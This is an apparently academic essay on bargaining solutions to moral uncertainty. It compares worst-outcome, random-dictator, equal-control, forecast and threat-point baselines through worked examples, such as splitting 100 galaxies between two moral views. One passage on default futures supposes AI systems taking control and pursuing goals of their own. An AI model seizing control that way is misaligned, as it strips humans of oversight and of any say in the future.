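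The damage can be much greater when credences are lopsided. Suppose there are two serious options, with 99% credence in a theory that favours one and 1% in a theory that favours the other. A third option is then added. The second theory ranks it no lower than its worse serious option, but for the first theory it is 100 times as far below the second choice as the second choice is below the first. Without the third option, the 1% theory would get a 1% chance of deciding, but adding it makes the 1% theory's favourite the Nash solution. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for such results, which is that the baseline lies far below the serious options for the high-credence theory and only slightly below them for the other. They consider it unclear whether real cases that raise worries about fanaticism meet this condition.

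Their remedy is to compute the worst-outcome point from the efficient options only. Every other application is at least as good as a4 on both theories and better on one, so a4 is excluded, the point returns to (10, 0), and a3 wins again. The sum rule with range normalization needs the same remedy, because a4 stretches the all-species theory's range from 10 to 70, which also changes the winner from a3 to a1. Measuring the range over only the efficient options prevents this. The example therefore doesn't favour either approach, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt likewise left the choice open in 2024.

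The remedy is incomplete because an efficient option can be just as absurd. Suppose a fifth applicant proposes a campaign worth 21 on the all-species theory, one point more than the leaflets, and −100 on the humans-only theory. No other option scores as high on the all-species theory, so this one is efficient. The worst-outcome point falls to (10, −100) even under the restricted definition, and the leaflets now beat disease eradication by 1,000 to 545. The humans-only theory has lost most of its influence because of one extreme option that is terrible by its standard and only slightly better than the leaflets by the other theory's. Someone could exclude such options by hand, but that person would again be choosing the baseline.

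### A random choice of winner

The random dictator point is the lottery in which one view, drawn with a probability equal to its weight, gets its favourite option. Constructing the lottery requires only the weights and each view's favourite option, so there is no need to work out how bad the outcomes could be. Utilities are needed only to determine what the lottery is worth to each view. The lottery is also arguably what the parties would fall back on if they respected each other's weights but had to settle the matter without a compromise. With two opposed options, the lottery is already efficient, so bargaining can't improve on it and the lottery itself is the solution. This is the same lottery that the Nash solution gave when the worst-outcome point was the baseline.

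With more options, the two baselines differ. In Abdullah's case, a2 is best on the all-species theory and a1 on the humans-only theory, so with equal weights the lottery is worth 15 on the first and 5 on the second. The disease project is worth 9 on the second theory but only 15 on the first, the same as the lottery. The Nash solution therefore includes some chance, t, of funding the leaflets. The gains over the lottery are 5t and 4 − 9t, and their product is highest at t = 2/9. Abdullah should fund the leaflets with probability 2/9 and disease eradication with probability 7/9, which is worth about 16.1 on the first theory and 7 on the second. The migraine project makes no difference, since it is not the best option on either theory.

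The extreme animal campaign does make a difference, because it replaces the leaflets as the all-species theory's top option. The lottery is then worth 15.5 and −45, disease eradication is slightly worse than the lottery on the all-species theory, and the solution is to fund the leaflets for certain. So the random dictator point protects against options that no view ranks first, but not against a view whose top option is disastrous for the others. Such a view does better than a similar view whose top option is less harmful to the others. This seems to me the more serious weakness of the lottery, since views with extreme top options are common.

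Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention a different problem and set it aside. If a theory has several equally good favourites, the lottery isn't well defined, because other theories may value those options very differently. Suppose A values every galaxy it gets equally, while B values only its first. With equal weights, each has a 50% chance of winning the draw. If A wins, it gets all 100 galaxies. If B wins, it takes one, and A gets either the other 99 or nothing, depending on how B's indifference is resolved. In the first case the lottery is worth 99.5 galaxies to A and half a galaxy to B, which leaves nothing to bargain over, so B ends up with half a galaxy. In the second case the lottery is worth only 50 galaxies to A, and the Nash solution gives B a whole galaxy, so B gets twice as much because its hypothetical win would have wasted the other 99.

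The natural fix is to draw a random order of all the views and let each one choose among the options that the views before it left tied. This removes the waste, yields the half galaxy and makes the baseline well defined. The result is still unattractive, because an easily satisfied view gets only half of the little it wants, although satisfying it fully would take just half a galaxy more from A.

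In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd objects that the random dictator point penalizes risk-averse theories. In Lloyd's example, an investment banker plans to give most of her earnings to charity. She has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are linear in money, the random dictator point leads to a 60–40 split. But if the health theory is risk-averse, with a utility equal to the square root of its share, a 60% chance of the whole budget is worth only as much to it as 36% of the budget for certain. This weakens its fallback, so the Nash solution gives it only about half of the money. With the worst-outcome point, it gets even less, three sevenths (43%).

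The utilities in these formulas come from choices among lotteries, so the square root may reflect only risk aversion. A theory can be risk-averse without holding that the second million does less good than the first. In that case Lloyd has a point, because it is hard to see why risk aversion should make the theory lose a sixth of its money. If the square root instead stood for diminishing returns, as when health charities run out of good projects, one might argue that a cause whose returns diminish quickly can fairly receive less.

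### Equal control

In the equal-control baseline, each view controls an equal or weight-proportional share of the resources and uses it alone. The health theory then starts with 60% of the budget, whatever its attitude to risk, instead of a chance at all of it. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant 2022) proposes this baseline for moral uncertainty. A person divides money and time among imagined sub-agents, each committed to one moral theory, in proportion to their credence in each theory, and the sub-agents then bargain. Lloyd develops the idea into a model economy with property rights and contracts. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) combines the idea with the Nash solution.

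Where the theories have nothing to offer each other, the baseline is also the result. The banker gives 60% to global health and 40% to future generations. Where they do, trade can lead far away from it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to the three, the theories' utilities are

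10f − 10c + 3m and −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each theory spends its half alone, the two programmes cancel out and both theories get 0. If both give to bed nets, both get 3, which is the Nash solution. (The worst-outcome and random dictator points lead to bed nets too.)

Plant doubts that such deals work when one theory has much more money than the other. If one has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer theory might lose less by letting the other cancel a little of its work than by giving up its priority. That is true if the only possible deal is for both to switch all their money. But with Jane's figures, both still gain from a pound-for-pound deal, because each loses 7 by redirecting one of its own pounds to bed nets and gains 13 when the other does the same.

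Theories can also trade across decisions. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person who is equally torn between two theories has 100 units to spend now and will have another 100 later. The first theory's top priority can only receive money now, and the second's only later. If each theory separately controls half of each budget, both get a utility of 750. If the first controls all the spending now and the second all the spending later, both get 1,100. This partly answers the complaint that the Nash solution gave Jenny different advice depending on whether she considered her two choices together or separately. Lloyd builds contracts about future choices into the model. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest that a person's options are the plans the person can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide on a plan for both choices, though not for the rest of her life, so she should consider the two together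 and choose the compromise. The limit of what someone can decide on is vague, but it is less arbitrary than Greaves and Cotton-Barratt feared.

Many choices involve nothing that can be divided among the theories. For these, Lloyd gives each theory a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to its credence, and lets the theories make contracts before the draw. The baseline is the random dictator point. Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with giraffes trapped in one mineshaft and canaries in another during a flood. One theory values the two species equally and the other ranks giraffes higher. Blocking one shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns all those in the other, while blocking neither saves 60% of both. With equal credences, the lottery is worth 15 to the first theory and 7.5 to the second. Blocking neither is worth 16 and 8, which is better for both, so they agree to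 it before the draw.

When there are several indivisible items to distribute, Lloyd holds a separate draw for each, while Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's lottery would award all of them to a single winner. With 100 galaxies and two equally weighted views, a single draw leaves one view with nothing, but separate draws would nearly always leave each with between 35 and 65. As the items get smaller and more numerous, the result of separate draws approaches proportional shares. This makes the tickets a natural extension of the equal-control baseline and removes most of the penalty for caution.

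A single choice with no room for compromise remains awkward. For example, someone might have 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two others, and 90% in one that forbids it. The tickets then give a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer the alternative of letting the theories bargain as if there would be a draw, then taking the option most likely to be drawn. That spares the man, but when there are only two options and no deal, it amounts to following the majority, so a theory with 49% credence could lose every time.

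### Whether equal control assumes its conclusion

The equal-control approach starts by assuming that resources are divided in proportion to credence, which seems like something a theory of moral uncertainty should derive. When there is no room for trade, the approach's only argument for a 60–40 split is that the split was 60–40 to begin with. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, by contrast, derive the proportional split for linear utilities from the worst-outcome point.

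Lloyd, and Kaczmarek and colleagues, argue that the baseline follows from the idea behind their approach. They compare a person with conflicting moral theories to a society with conflicting wants and too few resources. Societies often handle this by giving people property and letting them trade. If each theory is entitled to a fair share of the resources, the natural fallback is what it can achieve with that share, because using the share doesn't require the other theories' agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judge baselines by the verdicts they produce, and have no comparable reason for their own.

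I think this answers half of the objection. It explains why the fallback should be a share that each theory controls, rather than a lottery or a catastrophe, but not why a fair share is a proportional one. For that, the paper relies on the intuition that splitting is right in cases like the banker's, and it notes that some large donors already divide their giving in roughly this way. Lloyd considers whether this intuition is a bias. People who save for retirement tend to spread their money evenly over whatever funds they are offered, so they put four fifths into bonds if the menu lists four bond funds and one stock fund. Lloyd reports that the intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better than the one about investments, which is modest evidence for it. But the rival derivation also makes assumptions, because it needs credences as exponents, and someone who doubts that credences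 should set the shares can equally doubt that they should set the exponents.

Under equal control, the exponents still have one use, which is to stop a theory from gaining more when it is counted as several versions. Kaczmarek and colleagues use credences only to set the starting shares, and divide the gains from trade by the Nash solution with equal weights. They call this difference from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt unimportant for their purposes, but it matters when theories come in several versions. Suppose that a deal between two linear views adds 30 galaxies, so that each gains 15. If we count one of them as two identical views with half the starting share each, the product of gains includes its gain twice, and it gains 20. Weighting the exponents by credence returns its gain to 15.

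Each theory's share of resources follows its credence, so learning about ethics also redistributes resources. Plant worries that the approach can't account for the value of moral study, since a shift in credence benefits one sub-agent and harms another. Lloyd's solution is to make each sub-agent certain that its own theory is true. Suppose that two theories would each get 900 units from a compromise and 1,000 from full control, and an infallible oracle offers to reveal which theory is right. Each sub-agent expects the oracle to name its own theory, so both would give up anything less than 100 units for the answer. Maximizing expected choice-worthiness sets the same limit. The sub-agents agree only because they are sure of opposite answers, so it is less clear how they would value a philosophy course that usually leaves people slightly less certain of everything.

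An equal share is also only as well defined as the rules on what its holder may do with it. If the extreme campaign can be scaled down, the all-species theory's half of Abdullah's budget could go to it, and the humans-only theory would be no better protected than under the lottery. Property law has rules against harming the neighbours, but rival views are likely to differ on which uses of a share count as harm, especially when one of them is opposed to any use of resources.

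### A unit based on control

We can also use control to set the unit of a view's utility. In the forum post *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong describes a galactic republic that meets a slug whose only possession may be a leaf. If we normalize their utilities without regard to what they own, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production will go to the slug. Armstrong assumes a default outcome, such as each party using what it has for its own ends. He sets each party's utility to 0 at that outcome and to 1 at the outcome where it also makes all of the other's decisions, then maximizes the sum. The republic could gain at most a leaf from controlling the slug, so its unit is tiny and each of its preferences weighs heavily, while the slug could gain a galaxy, so its preferences weigh almost nothing.

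This reflects the parties' power, as intended, but the commenter Wei Dai pointed out that if both parties value resources linearly and one owns slightly more, that party gets all the resources. In the galaxy case, if A starts with 51 galaxies and B with 49, A has slightly less to gain from control, so each galaxy given to A counts for more and A gets all 100. Another reader pointed out the perverse consequence that A should refuse a chance to create 5 new galaxies for itself and 9 for B, because B would then own 58 to A's 56 and would get everything.

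Wei Dai also showed that the rule favours parties who are easily satisfied. Alice and Bob own one unit each. Alice's utility is linear, while Bob's rises one ninth as fast after the first unit and stops rising at 1.9 units. Because Bob can gain so little from controlling Alice, the rule multiplies his utility by ten, and he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units. The lotteries in Lloyd's example had the opposite effect, penalizing a view for caring less about additional resources.

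Armstrong replied that every sum rule treats linear parties in this way, and that real valuations are rarely linear. He also argued, much as Pivato does for a sum rule, that someone who doesn't know whom they will meet does better on average by accepting the risk of losing. Wei Dai's counterexample was a person who is equally likely to meet someone slightly richer and lose everything, or to meet someone with almost nothing and gain very little. Armstrong conceded that people who know this much about their prospects will prefer other rules, and said he had assumed complete ignorance. He had also suggested limiting the choice to deals that leave nobody worse off. For two linear parties who already own everything between them, that would rule out any transfer.

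The proposal still needs a default outcome, and Armstrong leaves open where it comes from. Two of his suggestions for replacing it are to imagine that the other party's decisions are made by an agent with exactly opposite preferences, or by a randomly selected agent. The first is close to the worst-outcome point, and the second is close to the random dictator point.

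## The status quo and the default future as baselines

Armstrong's rule needs a default outcome, and the obvious candidate is whatever would happen if the views made no agreement. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this kind of baseline exogenous because the options and the views' preferences don't determine it. Their two examples are doing nothing and doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

When one person is deciding, a status quo baseline can justify a habit just because it is already a habit. Suppose that James, who was torn between poverty and animal welfare, has been giving half of his budget to poverty and spending the rest on himself. He has 40% credence in the theory that favours poverty. If his current giving is the baseline, poverty keeps its 50% and gets 40% of the remainder, for a total of 70%. If the baseline is giving nothing, poverty gets 40%. If he already gave everything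 to poverty, a status quo baseline would leave nothing to bargain over, however much credence he had in the other theory.

### The present frozen, carried forward or forecast

When we divide the long-run future between views, "what would happen otherwise" can mean that the present state continues, that the present distribution of power persists, or that events go as we expect. Suppose nobody runs any of the 100 galaxies yet, and A and B are again linear and have equal weight.

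If we freeze the present, neither side owns a galaxy, so the baseline is (0, 0) and each side gets 50. But the sides may care about other things too. Factory farms slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year, according to Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Suppose that for A, continuing this forever would be as bad as losing 40 galaxies, and that any agreement would end it. A then starts from −40, and the linear formula gives it only 30 galaxies. The present also can't be frozen, so neither side can fall back on it. If B expects to have 80 galaxies without a deal, it will refuse 50.

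A baseline that carries present power forward assumes that each side uses the wealth, votes and weapons it has now. If A's adherents have 40% of the power and B's have 60%, and their rivalry would waste a fifth of 100 galaxies, the baseline is (32, 48). The Nash solution divides the 20 galaxies saved by an agreement equally, so A gets 42 and B gets 58. Esteban and Sákovics give power a larger role. They derive the agreement from how an open conflict would end, and describe it as the limit of a sequence of partial agreements. If a conflict over any number of galaxies would leave A with 32% of them and B with 48%, the sides can start by conceding each other 32 and 48 galaxies. A fight over the remaining 20 would bring A 6.4 and B 9.6, so they concede those as well, and so on. In the limit, A gets 40 galaxies and B gets 60, so power determines how the savings are divided as well as the baseline.

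The distribution of power changes over time, though. Forethought describes how people whose views favour saving could come to control most of the world's resources without persuading anyone else. If two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year, and one reinvests all of its return while the other spends half, the savers will own about 92% of the total after a century. But Forethought points out that this effect needs time, and there won't be enough if people soon make the major decisions and those decisions last. The distribution of power we should assume in the baseline therefore depends on when the galaxies will be divided.

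A forecast accounts for all such developments. If we expect B to end up with 80 galaxies and A with none, while 20 go to waste, the formula gives A only 10.

| Baseline | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state frozen | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Present power carried forward | 32 | 48 | 42 | 58 |
| Forecast default future | 0 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

A forecast also needs an assumption about what the parties will do after talks fail. The simplest is that each will pursue its own ends without trying to hurt the other. The forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* recommends this fallback, but Treutlein doubts that it is the right disagreement point.

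### Strikes, breakdowns and outside options

Even with a perfect forecast, it isn't obvious that gains should be measured from the default future. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares two models in which the parties take turns making offers. They want to settle because they are impatient in one model and because the talks might collapse in the other. As these pressures become very small, the result in both models approaches a Nash solution, but the appropriate disagreement point differs between them.

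*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a later survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), distinguishes what the parties get while a dispute lasts, what they get if an outside event ends the talks, and what each could get by walking out. Either of the first two can serve as the disagreement point, or baseline. What a party could get by walking out matters only if it is more than the party would get from bargaining.

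Suppose that a firm and its workers can earn 100 a day together. During a strike, the workers get 20 a day in strike pay and the firm gets nothing. If both sides are equally patient and nothing else could end the talks, the baseline is 20 for the workers and 0 for the firm, and the workers get 60. Suppose the workers could also find other jobs paying 50. This doesn't improve their position, because the firm knows they won't leave a job that pays 60 for one that pays 50. If the other jobs paid 70, the workers would get 70 and the firm would keep 30. Economists often use the other jobs as the baseline, which would give the workers 75 if those jobs paid 50 and 85 if they paid 70.

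The distinction matters just as much for the galaxies. Suppose neither side gets any galaxies while talks continue. If B can walk out at any time and be sure of 80, B has an outside option and gets 80, leaving A with 20. If instead some event could end the talks and leave B with 80, this is a breakdown point, and A gets as little as 10. If the figure were 40, an outside option would have no effect and the split would be 50–50, but a breakdown point could raise B's share to 70.

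How much a possible breakdown matters depends on how soon it is likely to come. Let λ be the rate at which talks break down and ρ the rate at which both parties discount the future. If a breakdown would give party i a utility of bᵢ, its baseline is

dᵢ = bᵢ·λ/(λ + ρ),

which is the value of the breakdown, discounted for the time it is likely to take. With a 1% yearly risk of breakdown and a 4% discount rate, B's 80 galaxies count as a baseline of 16, and A gets 42. If we swap the two rates, they count as 64 and A gets 18. A's share falls to 10 only when the risk of breakdown far outweighs impatience.

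Impatience can also affect the division directly. If talks can't break down and neither side gets anything from a stalemate, a party that discounts at 1% a year gets three quarters of the galaxies when the other discounts at 3%. A party that hardly discounts the future would get nearly everything.

These results depend on the rules of the talks. In the survey's main model, a party can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. If it can leave after the other side refuses its offer, as when someone makes a final offer by telephone and hangs up, there are several equilibria, and the threat to leave is credible in some of them. Binmore and colleagues mention with some concern that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used a somewhat different model and reached strikingly different conclusions about outside options.

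More important for a division among views, the survey's theory predicts what rational negotiators will agree on. The survey says this has only peripheral relevance to what a just agreement is or how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. An arbitrator should use these distinctions to reproduce the result of real negotiations, but needs a separate reason to use them when looking for a fair division.

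### Default futures shaped by AI

Forethought argues that the result of any bargaining between moral views depends sensitively on how power is distributed and on what would happen without an agreement, and that both can change over time. Timing can also matter because people's wants change as they get richer. If people bargain now, some might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they are rich, they may still want more of everything, which is much harder to satisfy.

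A small change to the galaxy case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that B's first galaxy is worth 100 units to it and every further one is worth 1, while A still values galaxies linearly. If both sides would get nothing without a deal, the Nash solution gives B one galaxy and A the other 99. But if B's side waits to negotiate until it has its first galaxy, only the other 99 are in dispute, and the two sides split them equally, so A gets 49.5 instead of 99.

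Forethought also describes several ways the future could go wrong even if many people want it to go well. It treats them as obstacles to a good future, but any of them could also be the default. In one, a small group has most of the power, so the default favours whatever views that group holds. If the group holds B, the baseline may be close to (0, 80), and A will do badly. If the group holds neither view and would leave both with nothing, the baseline is (0, 0), and A and B divide the galaxies equally.

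In another default future, nobody chooses the outcome, and evolutionary forces best explain it. Unsteered competition favours views whose adherents save, expand and have many children. A view that asks everyone to hold back will do badly, because others will outcompete its followers.

AI systems might also take control and pursue goals of their own. Most human views would then have no one acting for them, but this wouldn't make their baselines equal. A view's baseline depends on how it ranks the whole default future, and it may value some of what others produce for their own reasons. Forethought observes that people with almost any goals are likely to acquire knowledge, build complex systems and carry out feats of engineering. AI systems presumably would too, so a view that values these things in themselves might rank such a future fairly high. A view that mainly values human lives could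 rank it far below a future in which its adherents own no galaxies, which would leave that view in a very weak bargaining position.

### When the default is terrible for one view

We can calculate how weak that position is from the inequality behind Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's results on low-credence theories. Theory 1 has credence p₁ and prefers option a₁, while theory 2 has credence p₂ and prefers option a₂. Only these options and lotteries between them are available, and both are better than the baseline for theory 1. The Nash solution then picks a₂ outright if

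p₂/p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − d₁)] × [(u₂(a₂) − d₂) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

The first bracket compares what is in dispute for theory 1 with how far the baseline lies below theory 1's worse option. The second bracket equals 1 when theory 2's baseline is level with its worse option, and grows as that baseline gets lower.

Suppose theory 1 has 99% credence, theory 2 has 1%, and the two options differ by one unit on each theory. The default is 1,000 units below a₂ on theory 1 and level with a₁ on theory 2. The left side of the inequality is then 1/99, or about 0.0101, and the right side is 1/1,000 times 1, or 0.001. The inequality holds, so the option that the 1% theory ranks higher is chosen for certain.

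As in Abdullah's case, the result depends on percentage changes in the gains. Theory 1's gains are already so large that the dispute hardly affects them. Moving from a₂ to a lottery with a 1% chance of a₁ raises theory 1's gain by only 0.001% but lowers theory 2's by 1%. Even with 99 times theory 2's weight, theory 1's improvement counts for about a tenth as much as theory 2's loss.

If the default is D units below a₂ for theory 1, the solution gives a₁, the option theory 1 prefers, a probability of 0.99 − 0.01·D until this reaches zero. The probability therefore falls by one percentage point for every unit by which the default gets worse, to 49% at 50 units and zero at 99.

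This happens only if the default is much worse for one theory than for the other. If the default were also 1,000 units below a₁ for theory 2, the right side would be about 1, the inequality would fail, and the 99% theory would win outright. A default that is fairly good for theory 2 can also help it. If theory 2 values the default at four fifths of the way from a₁ to a₂, it can't accept any lottery that gives a₂ less than an 80% chance, whatever the credences are.

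A forecast of human extinction could well satisfy the inequality if one theory assigns enormous value to humanity's future and the other assigns it almost none. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that this result is unsurprising, since the high-credence theory has a very weak bargaining position, but that this doesn't make the result acceptable to someone who finds it fanatical. This seems right. Negotiators who dread a breakdown tend to make the concessions, but a person deciding between moral theories faces no such pressure. It would be strange to follow a theory that is almost certainly false because extinction is a disaster according to the theory that is almost certainly true.

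### Settling before the default is known

Nobody knows what the default future will be, so the parties can either settle now based on their expectations or wait until they know more. For two linear views, the choice often makes no difference on average. Suppose that without an agreement one side will end up with 80 galaxies and the other with none, and that each side is equally likely to get the 80. If they wait, each gets either 90 or 10, which is 50 on average. If they settle now, each has an expected fallback of 40 and gets 50.

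Both sides gain from settling early if they dislike gambles. Suppose each side's utility is the square root of its share. If they wait, the Nash solution will give about 93 galaxies to the side that turns out to be ahead and 7 to the other. Each side values this gamble the same as getting about 38 galaxies for certain. If they settle now, their expected fallbacks are equal, so each gets 50.

*Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points* (Thomson and Chun, 1990) studies bargaining rules under this kind of uncertainty. One condition in this literature requires that no party prefer waiting to settling now on the basis of expected fallback utilities. The Nash solution doesn't always meet it. For example, with the same square-root utilities, the default might give B either 80 galaxies or none, with equal chances, and give A none in either case. Waiting is then worth about as much to B's side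 as a guaranteed 69.9 galaxies, while settling now brings 68.5, so B's side will narrowly prefer to wait. For A's side, waiting is worth about 23.5 and settling brings 31.5.

A rule that always gives both sides equal gains in utility does meet the condition. Waiting amounts to a lottery over the settlements this rule would produce under each possible default, weighted by the probability of that default. This lottery gives both sides equal gains over their expected fallbacks. The parties can arrange the same lottery today, so settling now by the same rule gives each of them at least as much. In the example, B gets 80 galaxies by settling now, against the equivalent of about 72 from waiting, and A gets 20 against about 16.

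The same argument works for any rule that keeps the two gains in a fixed ratio. Ehud Kalai introduced these rules, and *Individual disagreement point concavity and the bargaining problem* (Bossert and Peters, 2022) characterizes them with a weaker version of the condition. Unlike the Nash solution, these rules require a common unit for the two sides, since their gains can't be compared without one. Other conditions on uncertain fallbacks are compatible with both approaches. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterizes a family of rules that includes both equal gains and the Nash solution.

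All of this assumes that the parties can attach probabilities to the possible defaults, which is hard to do for the far future. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, do without probabilities. In their model, each party judges a rule by the smallest gain it might bring them. A rule is efficient if no other pair of settlements would raise everyone's smallest gain. Bossert and Peters prove that under an efficient rule, if one party gains more under one default than under another, no other party gains less.

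The Nash solution fails this test when either side could be the one with 80 galaxies to fall back on. With square-root utilities, each side's smallest gain is about 0.7 units under the Nash solution and 1 under equal gains. But a side gets its smallest gain when it is ahead, because it then has the least to gain from a deal. When it is behind, it ends up with about 7 galaxies under the Nash solution and only 1 under equal gains. A pessimist who worries about what they will end up with, as most people presumably would, should therefore prefer the Nash solution.

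### Arguments for and against a forecast baseline

The main argument for using the default future is that no one will agree to less than they would get anyway. Even if B's negotiators accepted 50 galaxies when they could expect 80 without a deal, their successors would have a strong reason to break the agreement. The parties can also improve a forecast by learning about the world, because it can be right or wrong, unlike an imagined catastrophe or a lottery over dictators.

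As in the earlier dispute over A's 30 galaxies, this only sets a floor. If B must get at least 80, A could get anything from 0 to 20, and giving A 10 also assumes that the two sides should share the gains from agreement equally. When B's 80 was an outside option, negotiators respected the same floor but gave A the full 20.

The argument is also weaker when no one is negotiating, because an arbitrator doesn't need the consent of the most powerful. Using the forecast as the baseline then rewards whoever is ahead, whether through good judgement, luck or conquest. Forethought notes that oppressed groups won much of past moral progress by speaking up for themselves, which chickens and people who don't yet exist can't do. For the same reason, the default future will often be poor according to views that put the interests of such beings first.

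A forecast baseline also encourages a race to improve fallbacks. If B's side can raise its fallback from 40 galaxies to 80 before the talks begin, while A's stays at zero, the Nash solution raises B's share from 70 to 90. B's side would therefore be willing to spend up to 20 galaxies' worth of resources on raising its fallback, although this adds nothing to the total. An arbitrator could discourage the race by fixing the baseline at an early date, but the parties would then have to accept a baseline that later events may make obsolete.

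Parties can also dispute the forecast. Suppose A's side predicts a default of (20, 50) and B's side predicts (10, 60). A should get 35 galaxies on A's forecast but only 25 on B's. They can still reach a deal, because A's side will accept anything over 20 and B's anything over 60. If A's side instead predicts (50, 30) and B's predicts (20, 60), each expects the lack of a deal to waste 20 galaxies, yet together they demand at least 110. Sanchez-Pages concludes in *Bargaining and Conflict with Incomplete Information* that, in models where a fight is final, we should expect conflict whenever the parties are optimistic about how it would end. Optimists may also delay a deal because each side expects events to prove the other wrong.

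*Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) studies cases in which everyone knows what each agreement is worth to both parties, but only the party itself knows how much it dislikes having no agreement. Each party then has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without one. If B's side persuades an arbitrator that its fallback is 70 galaxies when it is really 50, it gains 10 galaxies. The problem is worse for views about the far future, because the arbitrator can't wait to see who was right.

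It is also unclear what a forecast "without agreement" should leave out. If talks fail this year, the parties may talk again in ten years, perhaps after a limited conflict, as in models that Sanchez-Pages reviews. A realistic forecast would include any later deal, but its terms would depend on another baseline. An arbitrator can avoid this regress by assuming that the parties never reach agreement, but then the baseline is no longer a forecast of what will happen if the present talks fail.

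## Threats and the search for a fair baseline

Even a forecast that rules out any later agreement has to assume something about how the parties will treat each other, most simply that each will pursue its own ends. But when the fallback affects the settlement, a party can choose its fallback action to influence the settlement, for example by making the other party's fallback worse. The threat point is the disagreement point that results when all parties choose their fallback actions for their effect on the settlement.

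### Nash's model of 1953

In his first paper on bargaining, Nash assumed that neither party could affect the other without the other's consent. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, dropped this assumption and added a stage before the bargaining, in which each party commits to an action it will carry out if there is no agreement. The payoffs from these two actions become the baseline, called the threat point. In the second stage, the parties state how much utility they demand, and they settle on the Nash solution measured from the baseline. Both can foresee this, so in the first stage each picks the action that leads to its own best settlement, given the other's action.

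For two linear views, the division depends only on the difference between the fallbacks. B's best fallback action is therefore the one that puts B furthest ahead of A, even if it lowers B's own fallback. An action that reduces B's fallback by one galaxy and A's by six shifts the difference by five galaxies in B's favour, which raises B's share by 2.5 galaxies.

This turns the first stage into a contest over who would come out ahead if the talks failed. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2017) gives an example in which two players can also pay each other. If player 1 chooses "top", the payoffs are (2, 1) or (−1, −2), depending on what player 2 does. If player 1 chooses "bottom", they are (−2, −1) or (1, 2). The best total is 3, and Nash's solution gives player 1 two units and player 2 one, because player 1 can choose "top" and end up one unit ahead whatever player 2 does.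 One might expect 1.5 each, since the game looks symmetrical in that each player can guarantee itself 0.

Nash also derived this solution from axioms. In Treutlein's presentation, one of the axioms added for threats is that removing some of a party's possible actions can never improve that party's result. This seems plausible, since it would be strange for a negotiator to do worse by having more options. But it also implies that a party never loses by acquiring a new way to hurt the other, which is a strong assumption for a theory of fair division.

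### A threat that makes bargaining worse than no bargaining

An example from Treutlein shows how badly the threatened party can do. A can help B or pursue its own aims. B can help A, pursue its own aims, or harm A. A's utility comes first in each pair.

| | B helps | B pursues its own aims | B harms A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A helps | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| A pursues its own aims | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

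If they don't bargain, each does best by pursuing its own aims, and both get 3. With that outcome as the baseline, the Nash solution is for both to help, which gives each 4.

Now suppose B commits to harming A if the talks fail. This would cost B one unit and A six, so the baseline moves from (3, 3) to (−3, 2). The relevant agreements are those in which A always helps and B helps some of the time. They lie on the line from (4, 4) to (2, 5), where B's utility is 6 minus half of A's. The product of gains is then

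(u + 3) × (4 − u/2),

where u is A's utility. It is highest at u = 2.5, which leaves B with 4.75. A always helps, and B helps only a quarter of the time. A ends up with less than the 3 it would have had if the two had never bargained, although B never carries out the threat. A can't defend itself by changing its own fallback action either. Helping B even after a breakdown would lower A's fallback to −4 and its settlement to 2.

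A threat is worth much less if carrying it out greatly harms the player who makes it. Kohlberg and Neyman extend Nash's solution to any number of players by letting every group threaten everyone outside it, then averaging the results over the groups that a player could belong to. Suppose four players get 1 unit each, and one of them can reduce everyone's payoff to 0. The solution gives that player 1.5 units and each of the others five sixths. If the player loses an extra unit by using this power, the player's share falls to 1.25, and if the extra loss is 2 units, the power adds nothing to the share. With only one other player, the power would add nothing even without an extra loss, since both players would lose the same amount.

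Kohlberg and Neyman apply the same calculation to a regulator whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. The regulator's position is worth 25% of the total output. If refusing approval for no valid reason carries an expected penalty equal to half of the lost output, that share falls to about 6%. So penalties can greatly reduce the value of a threat even if they don't make it impossible.

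### Whether anyone would carry the threat out

Once talks have failed, B would rather pursue its own aims and get 3 than harm A and get 2, so the threat works only if B can't change its mind. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) states this assumption explicitly, saying that Nash's solution covers games in which players can make irrevocable threats as well as enforceable agreements. *Commitments to Threat Strategies in Nash Bargaining* (Mao, 1993) points out that committing to a threat is in principle voluntary, and extends the model so that players also choose whether to commit.

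The difficulty of enforcing threats is not reason enough on its own to dismiss them. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, study parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts, and find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's original setting. Views that share a long future would presumably deal with each other repeatedly too.

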